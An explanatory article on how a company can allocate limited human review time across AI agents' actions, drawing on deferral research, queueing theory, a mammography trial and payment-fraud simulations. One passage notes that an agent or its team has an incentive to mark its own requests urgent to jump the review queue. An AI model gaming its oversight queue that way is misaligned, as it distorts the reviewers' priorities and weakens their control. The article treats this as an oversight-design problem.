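For cases of equal length, there is a proof that the best ranking runs from most to least valuable. The proof doesn't cover cases of different lengths, but the same reasoning applies to each minute, so those cases are ranked by value per minute.

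If each of the company's reviewers is independently absent on one day in ten, the first 300 minutes of the list get done on 99.9% of days, the next 300 on 97.2% and the last 300 on 72.9%. Starting with the grants avoids $45,800 a day on average, compared with $41,100 for leaving them until last.

Vanderschueren and colleagues also train their model on the expected value of the whole ranking, so mistakes near the top count for more. An ordinary classification model is trained to be equally accurate on every case, including the thousands that nobody will review.

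The study tested four models on 14 datasets from fraud detection, credit scoring, marketing and customer retention. A plain classification model had an average expected-profit score of 0.21. Accounting for the money at stake in each case raised the score to 0.29, and also training the model to rank cases raised it to 0.36. Slightly more than half of the gain came from including the money. The plain model scored highest on average precision, a standard measure of classification, so a company choosing by that measure would have picked the least profitable model. Results varied a lot between datasets. The assumed capacity was typically around 100 cases, close to the example company's 120.

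### Learning to defer

These rules assume that the company knows how well its reviewers do on each kind of case. Learning to defer, the approach that FALCON extends, can estimate this from data. It developed from a simpler approach in which software sends a person every case where its confidence is low, even though the person may be just as unsure. A system that learns to defer also estimates whether the person would do better.

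Most such systems compare the software with the reviewers case by case, or apply a fixed penalty to each deferral, and neither method keeps reviews within a budget. If one reviewer is better than the software and every colleague on all cases, the case-by-case comparison sends that reviewer everything. A fixed cut-off doesn't keep to a budget either, because the number of cases above it depends on what the agents do. At the example company, escalating every decision with at least a 2% chance of harm would produce 3,480 minutes of review a day, all of it for refunds and production changes and none for permission grants.

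A cut-off that worked when the company chose it can fail as the number of agent actions grows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces one false alarm per 100 harmless actions and 10,000 per million. If the example company's screening software had that rate across all classes, false alarms would take about 300 of the 900 minutes of review available each day. If the agents tripled their output, false alarms alone would take all of that time.

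Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, build the limits in. Their system, DeCCaF, has three parts:

1. A classification model estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. It learns from past cases that only one analyst saw, whereas earlier methods generally needed every analyst's verdict on every training case.
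3. A solver takes a batch of cases, such as one day's, and finds the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, given how many cases each analyst can take.

Both models are trained with more weight on cases where a mistake would be expensive. The workload limits apply only at the third step, so a manager can change them when someone is on holiday without retraining the models.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Screening software flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them among nine analysts and the classification model. It cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%, and did significantly better than the rival deferral method in five of six scenarios. In one typical scenario, where a missed fraud counts as 1, the cost per 100 cases was 4.6 for the classification model alone, 4.0 with cases assigned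 at random, 3.6 with the rival method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Half of the improvement therefore came from involving the analysts, even with cases assigned at random.

Alves and colleagues used synthetic analysts because no large public dataset has many people judging the same kind of case. They generated each verdict by flipping the correct answer with a probability that depended on the case. The applications were also synthetic, though modelled on real ones. The one inconclusive scenario is worrying for agent review because a missed fraud there cost 88 times as much as a false alarm, and errors about permission grants could easily be as lopsided. In that scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which verdicts would be correct were worse than chance.

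The solver does better because it compares people across the whole batch. Suppose one reviewer at the example company catches 80% of both bad grants and bad production changes, and another catches 30% of bad grants and 70% of bad changes. The first is better at both, but a minute from each avoids $142 in total if the first takes grants and the second takes changes, compared with $80 if they swap.

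Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy has a simple form. Each decision-maker, whether a person or a model, has a price, and a case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that price. This is the shadow price again, with a separate one for each reviewer. Since nobody knows the prices in advance, their method estimates them with a running tally. If a reviewer's target is a share α of the cases, then after each case:

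new tally = the larger of 0 and old tally + (1 if the reviewer got the case, otherwise 0) − α

Each reviewer's penalty is their tally times a constant. When a reviewer gets too many cases, the penalty rises and the system sends the next ones elsewhere until the tally falls. The system updates its accuracy estimates as it runs, so it doesn't need past verdicts to start.

On every dataset Wu and colleagues tried, this method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. One test used real people's classifications of noisy images, which is more realistic than using synthetic analysts. But the method receives the right answer immediately after each case, whereas a bad refund at the example company might not be discovered for weeks. It also counts every error equally, so the company would have to replace accuracy with harm avoided as the measure.

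### Cases that arrive one at a time

DeCCaF's solver needs a batch of cases to compare. If an agent is waiting for an answer, the company may have to decide whether to review a case before it has seen the rest of the day's cases. The mathematics of this goes back to work on sequential assignment in the early 1970s. The bar for accepting a case depends on how many reviews are left and how many cases are still to come:

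bar = expected value of the remaining cases if you save the review − expected value if you spend it

Suppose a reviewer has time for one more review today, and three production changes are still to come. A review of each is equally likely to be worth $90, $240 or $300, and the reviewer learns which only when the change arrives. Work backwards from the end:

- If the third change arrives and the review is still available, take it, whatever it is worth. On average that is $210.
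- When the second change arrives, waiting is worth $210. Take the change if it is worth $240 or $300. The average result from this point is ($240 + $300 + $210) / 3 = $250.
- When the first change arrives, waiting is therefore worth $250. Take it only if it is worth $300.

A change worth $240 is therefore worth reviewing if it comes second but not if it comes first. This policy avoids $267 of harm on average, compared with $210 for reviewing whatever comes first and $277 for someone who could see all three in advance. With two reviews available, the bars are lower:

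| Change arriving | Bar with one review left | Bar with two reviews left |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | $250 | $170 |
| Second | $210 | $0 |
| Third | $0 | $0 |

*Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (Dervovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for setting how valuable a case must be to get a review when cases arrive at random times. The method uses records of past days to estimate how often cases arrive and what they are worth. It was tested on two sets of card and payment transactions, with a fixed number of inspections a day. On the larger set, which covered 69 days of about 2,850 transactions each, it recovered more fraudulent money than any realistic alternative once reviewers could make at least 15 inspections a day. It caught fewer frauds than the alternatives because it reserved inspections for high-value transactions.

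The bars depend on future cases resembling past ones. In simulations, bars based on a tenfold error in the arrival rate lost up to 60% of the achievable value, and a tenfold error in the average value of a case lost about 80%. A company that has just deployed a new kind of agent could plausibly make errors that large. For steadier work, the example company could probably start each day with a bar of $35 a minute, raising it when review minutes are being used faster than planned and lowering it when they are being used more slowly. With 120 reviews a day, one case more or less hardly changes the bar until late in the afternoon.

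The system should also send fewer cases for review when there is a backlog, because each new case delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) shows that the best policy sends a case to an expert only if the software's accuracy on it is below a threshold, and that this threshold falls as the queue grows. In the paper's tests, a language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. A policy that treated this confidence as the model's accuracy did fairly well on mathematics questions. On medical exam questions, where confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, the same policy fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the best method that learned from the experts' answers did. The tests assumed that experts are never wrong, but the results suggest that adjusting the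 threshold carefully is of little use if the confidence scores are unreliable.

### A trial of allocation by risk

Most of the evidence above comes from simulations and old records. The strongest test of allocating human attention by risk is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

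In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists in the AI group did 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, and the false-positive rate was about the same.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find but that came to light before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. They narrowly did, but they didn't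 show that the method reduced interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group therefore had only 11 fewer cancers found after screening, but 76 more found at screening, so most of the extra cancers evidently would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may well have helped, but some may never have caused harm.

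The trial can't show how much of this was due to allocation. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists could see every risk score, and that for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The marks and the instruction could account for most or all of the extra cancers found. The safest conclusion about allocation is that removing the second reader from about 90% of examinations did no detectable damage when radiologists had this help.

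It worked partly because the software was very good at concentrating risk. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. A company would be fortunate to have scores that put nearly 90% of harmful decisions in the top tenth. The stakes of a low score were also smaller than they are for agents, because a woman with a low score still had one reader. At the example company, a decision with a low score gets none.

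### Classes that nobody reviews

The best plan for the example company leaves all of its refunds, emails and edits unreviewed. These make up 98% of its decisions and carry $12,700 of expected harm a day. Review time prevents far more harm elsewhere, but without reviewing any of them, the company can't tell whether the $12,700 estimate is still right. Someone who knew the rule could also exploit it, for instance by committing refund fraud.

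The usual remedy is a minimum quota of reviews for each class, regardless of its value per minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a related measure, reserving a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves. It argues that this would keep them engaged, maintain their skills and provide training data.

The shadow price shows what a quota costs:

cost of a quota review = shadow price × minutes − value of the review

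For a refund, that is $105 − $7 = $98. Reviewing ten refunds, ten emails and ten edits a day would take 90 minutes from production changes. The company would review 15 fewer changes, allowing $3,150 more harm there, and would prevent $85 of harm in the three neglected classes. The net cost is about 6% of the $49,000.

Reviewing a quota of ten refunds a day is probably worth the cost. The company allows refunds by default because it believes that 2% are harmful. If the true figure were 10%, each refund would lose $23 on average and the company should refuse them all, which would save $18,400 a day. The quota would cost $19,600 over 20 days, roughly one day's losses from the mistake. If reviewers catch 70% of harmful refunds and wrongly reject 3% of the others, they would reject about 19 of the 200 they review in that time instead of the expected 9, which is enough to prompt a closer look.

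The case for a review quota is much weaker for edits. If reviewers checked ten a day and 0.5% were harmful, they would see one harmful edit every 20 days and catch one about every 29. The average loss is only $20, so even a large error in the estimated harm rate would cost the company little. The quota would also be almost useless as a deterrent, because each edit would have a 0.14% chance of being seen. Equal quotas for every class are therefore hard to justify. Review time should go mainly to classes where a wrong estimate would change the default and that change would be worth a lot of money. The company can cut the quota for edits to a few a week.

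## Ordering the queue when agents wait for an answer

Once the company has chosen which decisions to escalate, its reviewers still have to decide what order to take them in. The order matters because an agent that needs approval before it acts sits idle until a reviewer answers. Agents that have already acted can keep working, but if an action was harmful, the harm continues until a reviewer gets to it.

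Both costs grow with time, so the company can express each in dollars per minute. For a blocked agent, the cost is the loss that each minute of delay causes the people who need the result. For an action already taken, it is the probability that the action is harmful times the damage a harmful action does per minute. If 1% of permission grants are harmful and a harmful grant allows $500 of damage a minute, each grant left active and unreviewed costs $5 a minute on average. For social media, *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) measures this cost by the views a post gets while it waits for review.

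The harm from delaying a review is separate from the expected harm of the decision itself. A blocked permission grant can't do any damage while it waits, however harmful a bad one might be, so it may be worth reviewing but can still wait until the afternoon.

### How long a case waits

The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach a reviewer per hour, and the service rate is the number the reviewer could finish per hour if cases were always waiting. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, which is the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work takes up. At three minutes a case, the service rate is 20 an hour, so 18 arrivals an hour give a utilisation of 90%.

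Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for a single queue to people who check AI output:

mean wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

The wait ends when the review begins. c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. When c² = 1, the middle term disappears, and the share of cases that wait longer than a time t is utilisation × e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × t).

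| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 6% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 33% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 58% |

The reviewer has spare time in all three rows. Queues still form because cases sometimes arrive close together, and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to clear them. At 18 arrivals an hour, one more case per hour adds 30 minutes to everyone's wait, or about ten hours of total waiting for each extra case. At 15 an hour, each extra case adds only about one hour in total.

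The formula assumes one reviewer, utilisation below 100%, and cases that arrive independently at a steady rate. It gives a long-run average. Unless unfinished cases carry over, each five-hour day starts with an empty queue and would usually end before waits had built up to 57 minutes.

Agents' requests probably violate the assumption about arrivals, since one job can trigger several at once. John Kingman's approximation accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²) with the equivalent of c² for the gaps between arrivals. If that value were 4, the 27-minute wait would become about 68 minutes.

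Waits also get longer when review times vary more. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but the same people have to repair any errors they miss, and a few repairs take very long. This raises c² from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI drafts and 33 without. A company whose reviewers also clean up after bad agent decisions should include that work in its review times.

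The example company's best plan fills all 900 minutes. If the 120 cases arrived at random and every agent had to wait for its answer, the backlog would keep growing. Leaving a tenth of the time free would prevent this, but at a shadow price of $35 a minute it would give up $3,150 of avoided harm a day. It would be better to fill that tenth with work that nobody is waiting for, such as checks of finished jobs.

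Reviewers should also share one queue if they can all handle the same cases. When three reviewers each have a separate queue with 18 arrivals an hour, agents wait an average of 27 minutes. If the same 54 cases an hour go into one queue and whoever is free takes the next, the average wait falls to about 8 minutes, because no reviewer sits idle while a colleague has a backlog.

### Letting urgent cases go first

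Suppose 2 of the 18 cases an hour are urgent. The reviewer finishes the current case, then takes any urgent case before a routine one. The reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and with exponentially distributed review times, the current case has an average of three minutes left, however long it has already taken. A new arrival therefore waits an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 minutes for the current case to finish.

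An urgent arrival also waits for the urgent cases ahead of it. Urgent work takes up 10% of the reviewer's time, so if the average urgent wait is U, the urgent cases already in the queue represent 0.1 × U minutes of work:

U = 2.7 + 0.1 × U, so U = 3 minutes

A routine arrival waits for the case in hand, for everything already in the queue, and for any urgent cases that arrive while it waits. If its average wait is R, then:

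R = 2.7 + 0.1 × U + 0.8 × R + 0.1 × R, so R = 30 minutes

In general, if w is the mean time left on the case in hand:

urgent wait = w / (1 − urgent utilisation)

routine wait = w / [(1 − urgent utilisation) × (1 − total utilisation)]

Giving urgent cases priority cuts their wait from 27 minutes to 3 and raises the wait for routine cases from 27 minutes to 30. The average over all 18 cases is still 27 minutes, so priority only moves the waiting from some cases to others. This is worthwhile if a minute of delay does more harm in urgent cases than in routine ones.

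The trade-off gets worse as more cases count as urgent. If 16 of the 18 were urgent, they would wait 13.5 minutes each and the other two would wait two and a quarter hours. An agent, or the team that runs it, has an incentive to mark its own requests urgent, so the company should set the label based on the kind of action and who is waiting for it.

Giving urgent cases priority also makes it safe to fill a reviewer's spare time with short, non-urgent work. Even if three-minute checks kept the reviewer constantly busy, urgent cases would wait only about 3.3 minutes. They would wait longer if the reviewer filled the time with permission grants that take 15 minutes each to review, since an urgent case could arrive just after one of those reviews had started.

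### Which case to take next

With more than two levels of urgency, the company needs a score for each case. The standard score is the delay cost per minute divided by the minutes the review takes. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule because they multiply the delay cost, c, by the service rate, μ, which is one divided by the review time. Wayne Smith published a version for a fixed list of jobs in 1956, and Gocmen and colleagues trace the result for queues to David Cox and Walter Smith in 1961.

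Swapping two neighbouring cases shows why the rule works. Suppose a production change has a delay cost of $4 a minute and takes 6 minutes to review, while a permission grant has a delay cost of $6 a minute and takes 15. If the change goes first, the grant waits 6 minutes longer, which costs $36. If the grant goes first, the change waits 15 minutes longer, which costs $60. Dividing delay cost by review time gives the change a score of 0.67 and the grant 0.40, so the rule puts the change first, even though each minute of delay costs more for the grant.

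The cμ rule is optimal when the harm from delaying each case grows at a known, constant rate and every case eventually gets reviewed. It doesn't account for reviewer fatigue. If reviewers catch fewer errors as the day goes on, it may be better to review high-stakes cases early, even when their agents can wait.

Each extra minute of delay often does more harm than the last. An agent's edit is easy to undo until other people build on it, and a software release can be ten minutes late but not a day. The usual adjustment is to score each case by the harm another minute of delay would do, so that a case moves up the queue as it waits. Gocmen and colleagues cite proofs that this is close to optimal when reviewers are busy nearly all the time.

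Deadlines change the rule more, because some cases may leave the queue without a review. If reviewers can meet every deadline, taking the case with the earliest deadline first will do so. When there are too many cases, that order wastes reviews on cases that are about to expire, and it makes more sense to rank cases by the total damage still to come. Theorists call this ranking the cμ/θ rule, where θ is the rate at which cases leave unreviewed. Suppose one action does $10 of damage a minute for five minutes, another does $4 a minute for an hour, and each takes three minutes to review. A reviewer with time for both should start with the first, since delaying it costs $30 and delaying the second costs $12. A reviewer with time for only one should choose the second, which prevents $240 of damage instead of $50.

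Gocmen and colleagues show that both rules can fail when nobody knows how a case will develop. In their example, one text and one video arrive each period, and the reviewer can check one post per period. An unreviewed text causes a loss of 2 a period for five periods. An unreviewed video causes a loss of 3 in its first period, then has an even chance of either becoming popular and causing a loss of 6 a period for four more periods, or causing no further loss. Both rules always pick the new video, so every text goes unreviewed and the average loss is 10 a period. It's better to wait one period to see whether a video becomes popular, review it if it does, and review a text otherwise. By my arithmetic, the average loss is then 8 a period.

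The practical version multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of the post's recent views and a capped prediction of its future views. In simulations with real YouTube view counts and invented violation probabilities, it matched existing methods with 11–20% fewer reviewer hours. A similar method could work for permission grants that are already active, if the company can see whether anybody has used the new access yet.

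### Agents that can work while they wait

An agent with other work to do loses little by waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and sometimes lack a piece of information. Each agent can search its records for it, ask the person, or get on with other parts of its task. If every agent is stuck and only the person can help, the best policy is to answer the question with the highest delay cost first. This is the cμ rule when all answers take equally long.

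When agents can search for answers while they wait, no rule that scores each task separately always gives the right order. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. If a third task arrives whose agent can't find the answer alone, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for the third task.

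Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and did 18–31% better than three common rules for when to ask.

These are questions about missing facts, which differ from approvals because an agent can't search its records for permission to change a live system. But one of their results should carry over to approvals. An agent with useful work left should often ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. A coding agent that will need approval for a production change in half an hour could send the request now and finish its tests in the meantime, provided the change is already final.

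### Admitting fewer cases when the queue is long

So far the queue has taken whatever arrives. Lykouris and Weng let its length decide what gets in. For each type of post k, write r for the expected loss per period from relying on the software's decision, ℓ for the number of periods the post stays relevant, and Q for the number of posts of that type already waiting. The algorithm sends a new post to reviewers only if:

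β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

The left side is the loss from never reviewing the post, scaled by a constant β. The right side stands for the congestion the post would add. If the left side is 6, the algorithm admits a post when six or fewer of its type are waiting, so the queue for that type never exceeds seven.

When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest μ_k × Q_k, the service rate times the queue length, and takes its oldest post. The stakes affect this choice only indirectly, because a type with more at stake can build up a longer queue and so get served sooner.

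Lykouris and Weng compare the algorithm's loss with that of an idealised system with the same number of reviewers. They prove that the extra loss per period grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant. If that time grew 100-fold, the limit on the extra loss would rise about tenfold, whereas the extra loss of a fixed rule can rise 100-fold. They also prove that no deterministic rule can keep growth slower than the square root in every setting.

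They then simulated two types of post over 500,000 periods. Posts arrived faster than reviewers could handle them, and review capacity fell by more than three-quarters for 1,000 of every 5,000 periods. They compared the algorithm with leaving everything to the software, reviewing everything, always admitting only one type (equivalent to a fixed threshold here), and adjusting admissions to the current arrival and staffing rates without looking at the queue. The algorithm's extra loss stayed close to zero. The alternatives did much worse, and their losses generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed relevant.

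The comparison is a little generous, because the idealised system in this test had to review each post in the period it arrived instead of saving some for quieter times. The simulation also assumed perfect reviewers and known distributions of harm. Still, it gives a good reason to look at the queue itself, since even the rule that was given the arrival and staffing rates fell behind because it didn't adjust for a backlog that had already formed.

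Admitting fewer cases when reviewers are busy lets more risk through. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the lowest probability of error at which a check is worthwhile. This threshold has the same form as the one the shadow price sets for each class, except that the price of reviewer time rises with the queue. In one of their examples, a shift towards riskier drafts makes reviewers busier and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. That is sensible for a team of fixed size, but it reduces the scrutiny each risky case gets just as such cases become more common. A company should treat a sharp rise in its threshold as a reason to find more reviewers or slow its agents down.

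### When held payments time out

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a queue where an unanswered case goes through by default. Pix is Brazil's instant-payment system. Its transfers settle in seconds, and the sender's bank can't reverse them. The bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, but the payment then settles unless an analyst has refused it. The simulated team normally has six analysts, who take a median of six minutes per case.

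When the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of held payments timed out under a fixed rule. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when payments arrived cut that to 2%, and cut the share of victims' money lost from 27% to 12%. The example company could look for a similar gain by checking when its agents send requests.

The study also compared ways of choosing which payments to hold:

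| Rule | Money lost, six analysts | Money lost, three analysts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Let every payment through | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Hold payments above a fixed score, up to an hourly limit | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| Raise the score needed as the queue grows | 22.1% | 31.4% |
| Hold above a fixed score, refuse the highest scores outright | 12.1% | 32.0% |

The rule that refuses some payments outright is clearly best with six analysts, but with three it does no better than the queue-aware rule, because 77% of its held payments time out, compared with 12%. Ten new runs with four analysts didn't confirm the lead that the queue-aware rule appeared to have in an early run.

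Zeimarani and colleagues focus on comparing those two rules, but only one of them refuses payments without review, so the comparison can't show much about the value of watching the queue. The fixed rule with an hourly limit is a better comparison for the queue-aware rule, since both only hold payments for people to check. The queue-aware rule lost about 20 percentage points less money than that fixed rule at both team sizes. Combining it with outright refusals might reduce losses further, but the study didn't test that.

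The queue-aware rule failed when the fraud scores were poor. With a scorer that ranked a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one 87% of the time, too many payments scored above 0.999, the highest threshold the rule could set, so it kept holding them however long the queue grew. About 99% timed out, and the loss was 75%, barely better than doing nothing. A version that held a shrinking share of payments, whatever their scores, kept working with somewhat worse scorers but lost more money when the scores were good. With the worst scorer, the fixed rule failed by refusing 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days.

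The simulation used assumed review times and catch rates and applied each rule at every bank at once, so a rule could also stop stolen money at later transfers. The percentages therefore won't carry over to agents, but the failure at the top of the scale easily could, because it requires only a capped threshold and a scoring model that gives too many actions its highest score.

### How many agents one person can supervise

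A simple estimate comes from research on people who control several robots, where it goes by the name of fan-out:

number of agents = (running time + attention time) / attention time

Running time is how long an agent works between requests, and attention time is how long the person spends on each request. If each agent runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can handle (27 + 3) / 3 = 10 agents.

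That number is a ceiling, since it works only if the agents take turns perfectly. In practice two will sometimes ask at once, and one of them has to wait. The ordinary waiting formula doesn't quite fit, because a blocked agent sends no new requests and so the queue limits itself. Engineers have a version for one mechanic who looks after several machines. With exponentially distributed running and attention times, it gives:

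| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Mean wait per request | Output, in agents that never wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes | 4.8 |
| 7 | 64% | 2.9 minutes | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes | 8.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 16 minutes | 9.8 |

Ten agents do the work of about eight. Going from ten to fifteen adds only one and a half agents' worth of output and takes up nearly all of the person's time. With these figures, five to eight agents seems more reasonable, especially if the person has other work.

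Switching between agents lowers the ceiling further. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 58% rated keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding. If remembering what an agent was doing added one minute per request, the ceiling would fall from 10 agents to fewer than 8, even without any queueing.

Longer runs have the opposite effect. Anthropic found that Claude Code was working for longer without human input, and doubling the running time to 54 minutes would raise the ceiling from 10 to 19. But a longer run usually leaves more to check, and if attention time also doubled, the ceiling would stay at 10.

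### When the queue overflows

Even if a company plans well, on some days more cases will arrive than reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level, and tracking how long requests have waited. The company also has to decide in advance what to do with the excess cases. It can keep them blocked, let them proceed and undo them later if necessary, slow the agents, or review only a sample.

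Blocking suits actions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. It isn't the same as refusing, because a good request loses only the cost of the delay. A request is worth holding as long as the remaining wait is shorter than:

longest worthwhile wait = value of the review / delay cost per minute

Reviewing a permission grant avoids $1,400 of harm at a 70% catch rate. If an engineer without access costs the company $2 a minute, the grant is worth holding for up to 700 minutes, or nearly 12 hours. Reviewing a refund avoids $7 of harm, so if a waiting customer costs ten cents a minute, the limit is 70 minutes. Minutes already spent waiting don't count toward either limit, since the company can't get them back.

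Letting the action proceed before review suits workspace edits and other actions that are easy to undo, but if the backlog is long, other work may depend on them before anyone checks. A company that does this should set a deadline for review and stop letting new actions through if reviewers start to miss it.

Slowing the agents is the only option that deals with the cause. Reducing arrivals from 19 an hour to 18 cuts the mean wait from 57 minutes to 27, and every escalated case still gets a review. Slowing the agents also reduces output, so it makes sense to pause the least valuable work first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests doing this and adding reviewers. Blocking slows agents too, but only those that can't do anything else while they wait. An agent that moves on to another task can keep adding requests to the queue.

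When there are many low-stakes cases, such as customer emails, reviewers can check a random sample and let the rest proceed without review. If they instead check whatever they reach before the end of the day, they will miss most of the cases from the busiest hours, when the agents may be behaving differently.

The example company could hold permission grants until someone reviews them, pause low-value jobs when production changes pile up in the queue, let edits proceed, and review a sample of emails. It shouldn't approve a grant automatically because the queue is full or a timer has run out. If it did, anyone who could flood the queue with harmless requests could get a harmful one through without review.

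## Keeping some reviews for learning

Under its best plan, the example company spends all 900 minutes reviewing permission grants and production changes. The plan depends on estimates of how often each kind of decision is harmful, but these reviews can test the estimates only for those two kinds. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which a label exists only where an earlier choice made it possible to get one.

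*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released them, so its records can't show how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Medicine has an older version of this problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 1983 work on "verification bias". If doctors follow a first test with the definitive one for only some patients, their records can misstate how accurate the first test was.

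The problem also affects comparisons between systems. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system usually come from the one it would replace. If the example company tested a new risk score on its own review records, it would learn how well the score works on grants and production changes but nothing about refunds.

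### A wrong score that nothing corrects

Suppose the agents start making a new kind of production change, to billing settings, 20 times a day. 10% of these changes are harmful, but the company initially estimates 3%, its average for production changes. On the first day, reviewers check all 20 and find nothing wrong. At a 70% catch rate, each review has a 7% chance of finding harm, so the chance of finding nothing in all 20 reviews is 0.93²⁰, or 23%. The company then lowers its estimate to 2%.

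A production change is worth reviewing only if its chance of harm is at least 3%. The estimate for billing changes is 2%, so reviewers stop seeing them, and without new labels the estimate stays there. If the mistakes overcharge many customers by a little, it may take months of complaints before anyone notices. Reviewing all 20 billing changes would take 120 minutes and avoid $14,000 of harm a day, whereas spending those minutes on other production changes avoids $4,200. One unlucky day therefore costs the company the difference, $9,800, every day from then on.

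An error in the other direction corrects itself. If the company believed that 10% were harmful when only 1% were, reviewers would keep checking, find very little, and lower the estimate.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove a general version in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. They consider a model that learns only from the cases it selects, where one kind of case makes up a tenth of the total and shares no features with the rest. If the true value of these cases is just above the cut-off, there is a fixed chance that the starting data put them below it. The model may then never select another one, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time. The proof depends on these cases sharing no features with the others. If billing changes resembled other production changes, labels on those changes would help to correct the score for billing. The trap is a real risk but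 not a certainty, and the paper also cites a study of spam filtering in which adding random checks worked less well than trusting the model.

### Rules for choosing informative cases

Active learning means choosing which cases to label so that a model improves as much as possible per label. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the case the model is least sure about. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 when the probability of harm, p, is 50% and 0 when the model is certain:

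entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Another rule trains several models on the same labels and picks the case where their predictions differ most. One measure of this, known as BALD, is:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

This is zero when the models agree, even if they all put the probability at 50%.

The most direct rule asks how much a label would improve later choices. For each possible verdict, it updates the models and works out whether allowing or blocking would then be better:

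learning value = N × (average best result after the label − best result now)

N is the number of similar decisions still to come, and the "best result" is the expected gain per decision from the better default.

The table applies these rules to five decisions. It assumes two equally credible models, a reviewer who never errs, and 1,000 more gift-card refunds over the coming month. A sound refund gains $30, as before, a sound email gains $5, and a sound edit gains $1. The last column shows the value of reviewing the current case alone.

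| Decision | Probability of harm, models 1 and 2 | Entropy | Disagreement | Learning value | Value for this case |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine workspace edit | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.05 | 0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Edit from a vague instruction | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Unusual customer email | 10%, 80% | 0.99 | 0.40 | $0 | $2.75 |
| Refund to a gift card | 1%, 10% | 0.31 | 0.03 | $1,030 | $27.50 |
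| Permission grant | 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the vague edit, where only $20 is at stake and the models agree. Sampling by disagreement picks the email, although the company should block it whichever model is right, because an email is worth sending only if its chance of harm is below 2.4%. To prevent harm today, the company should review the grant. A random draw from the day's work would most likely pick a routine edit.

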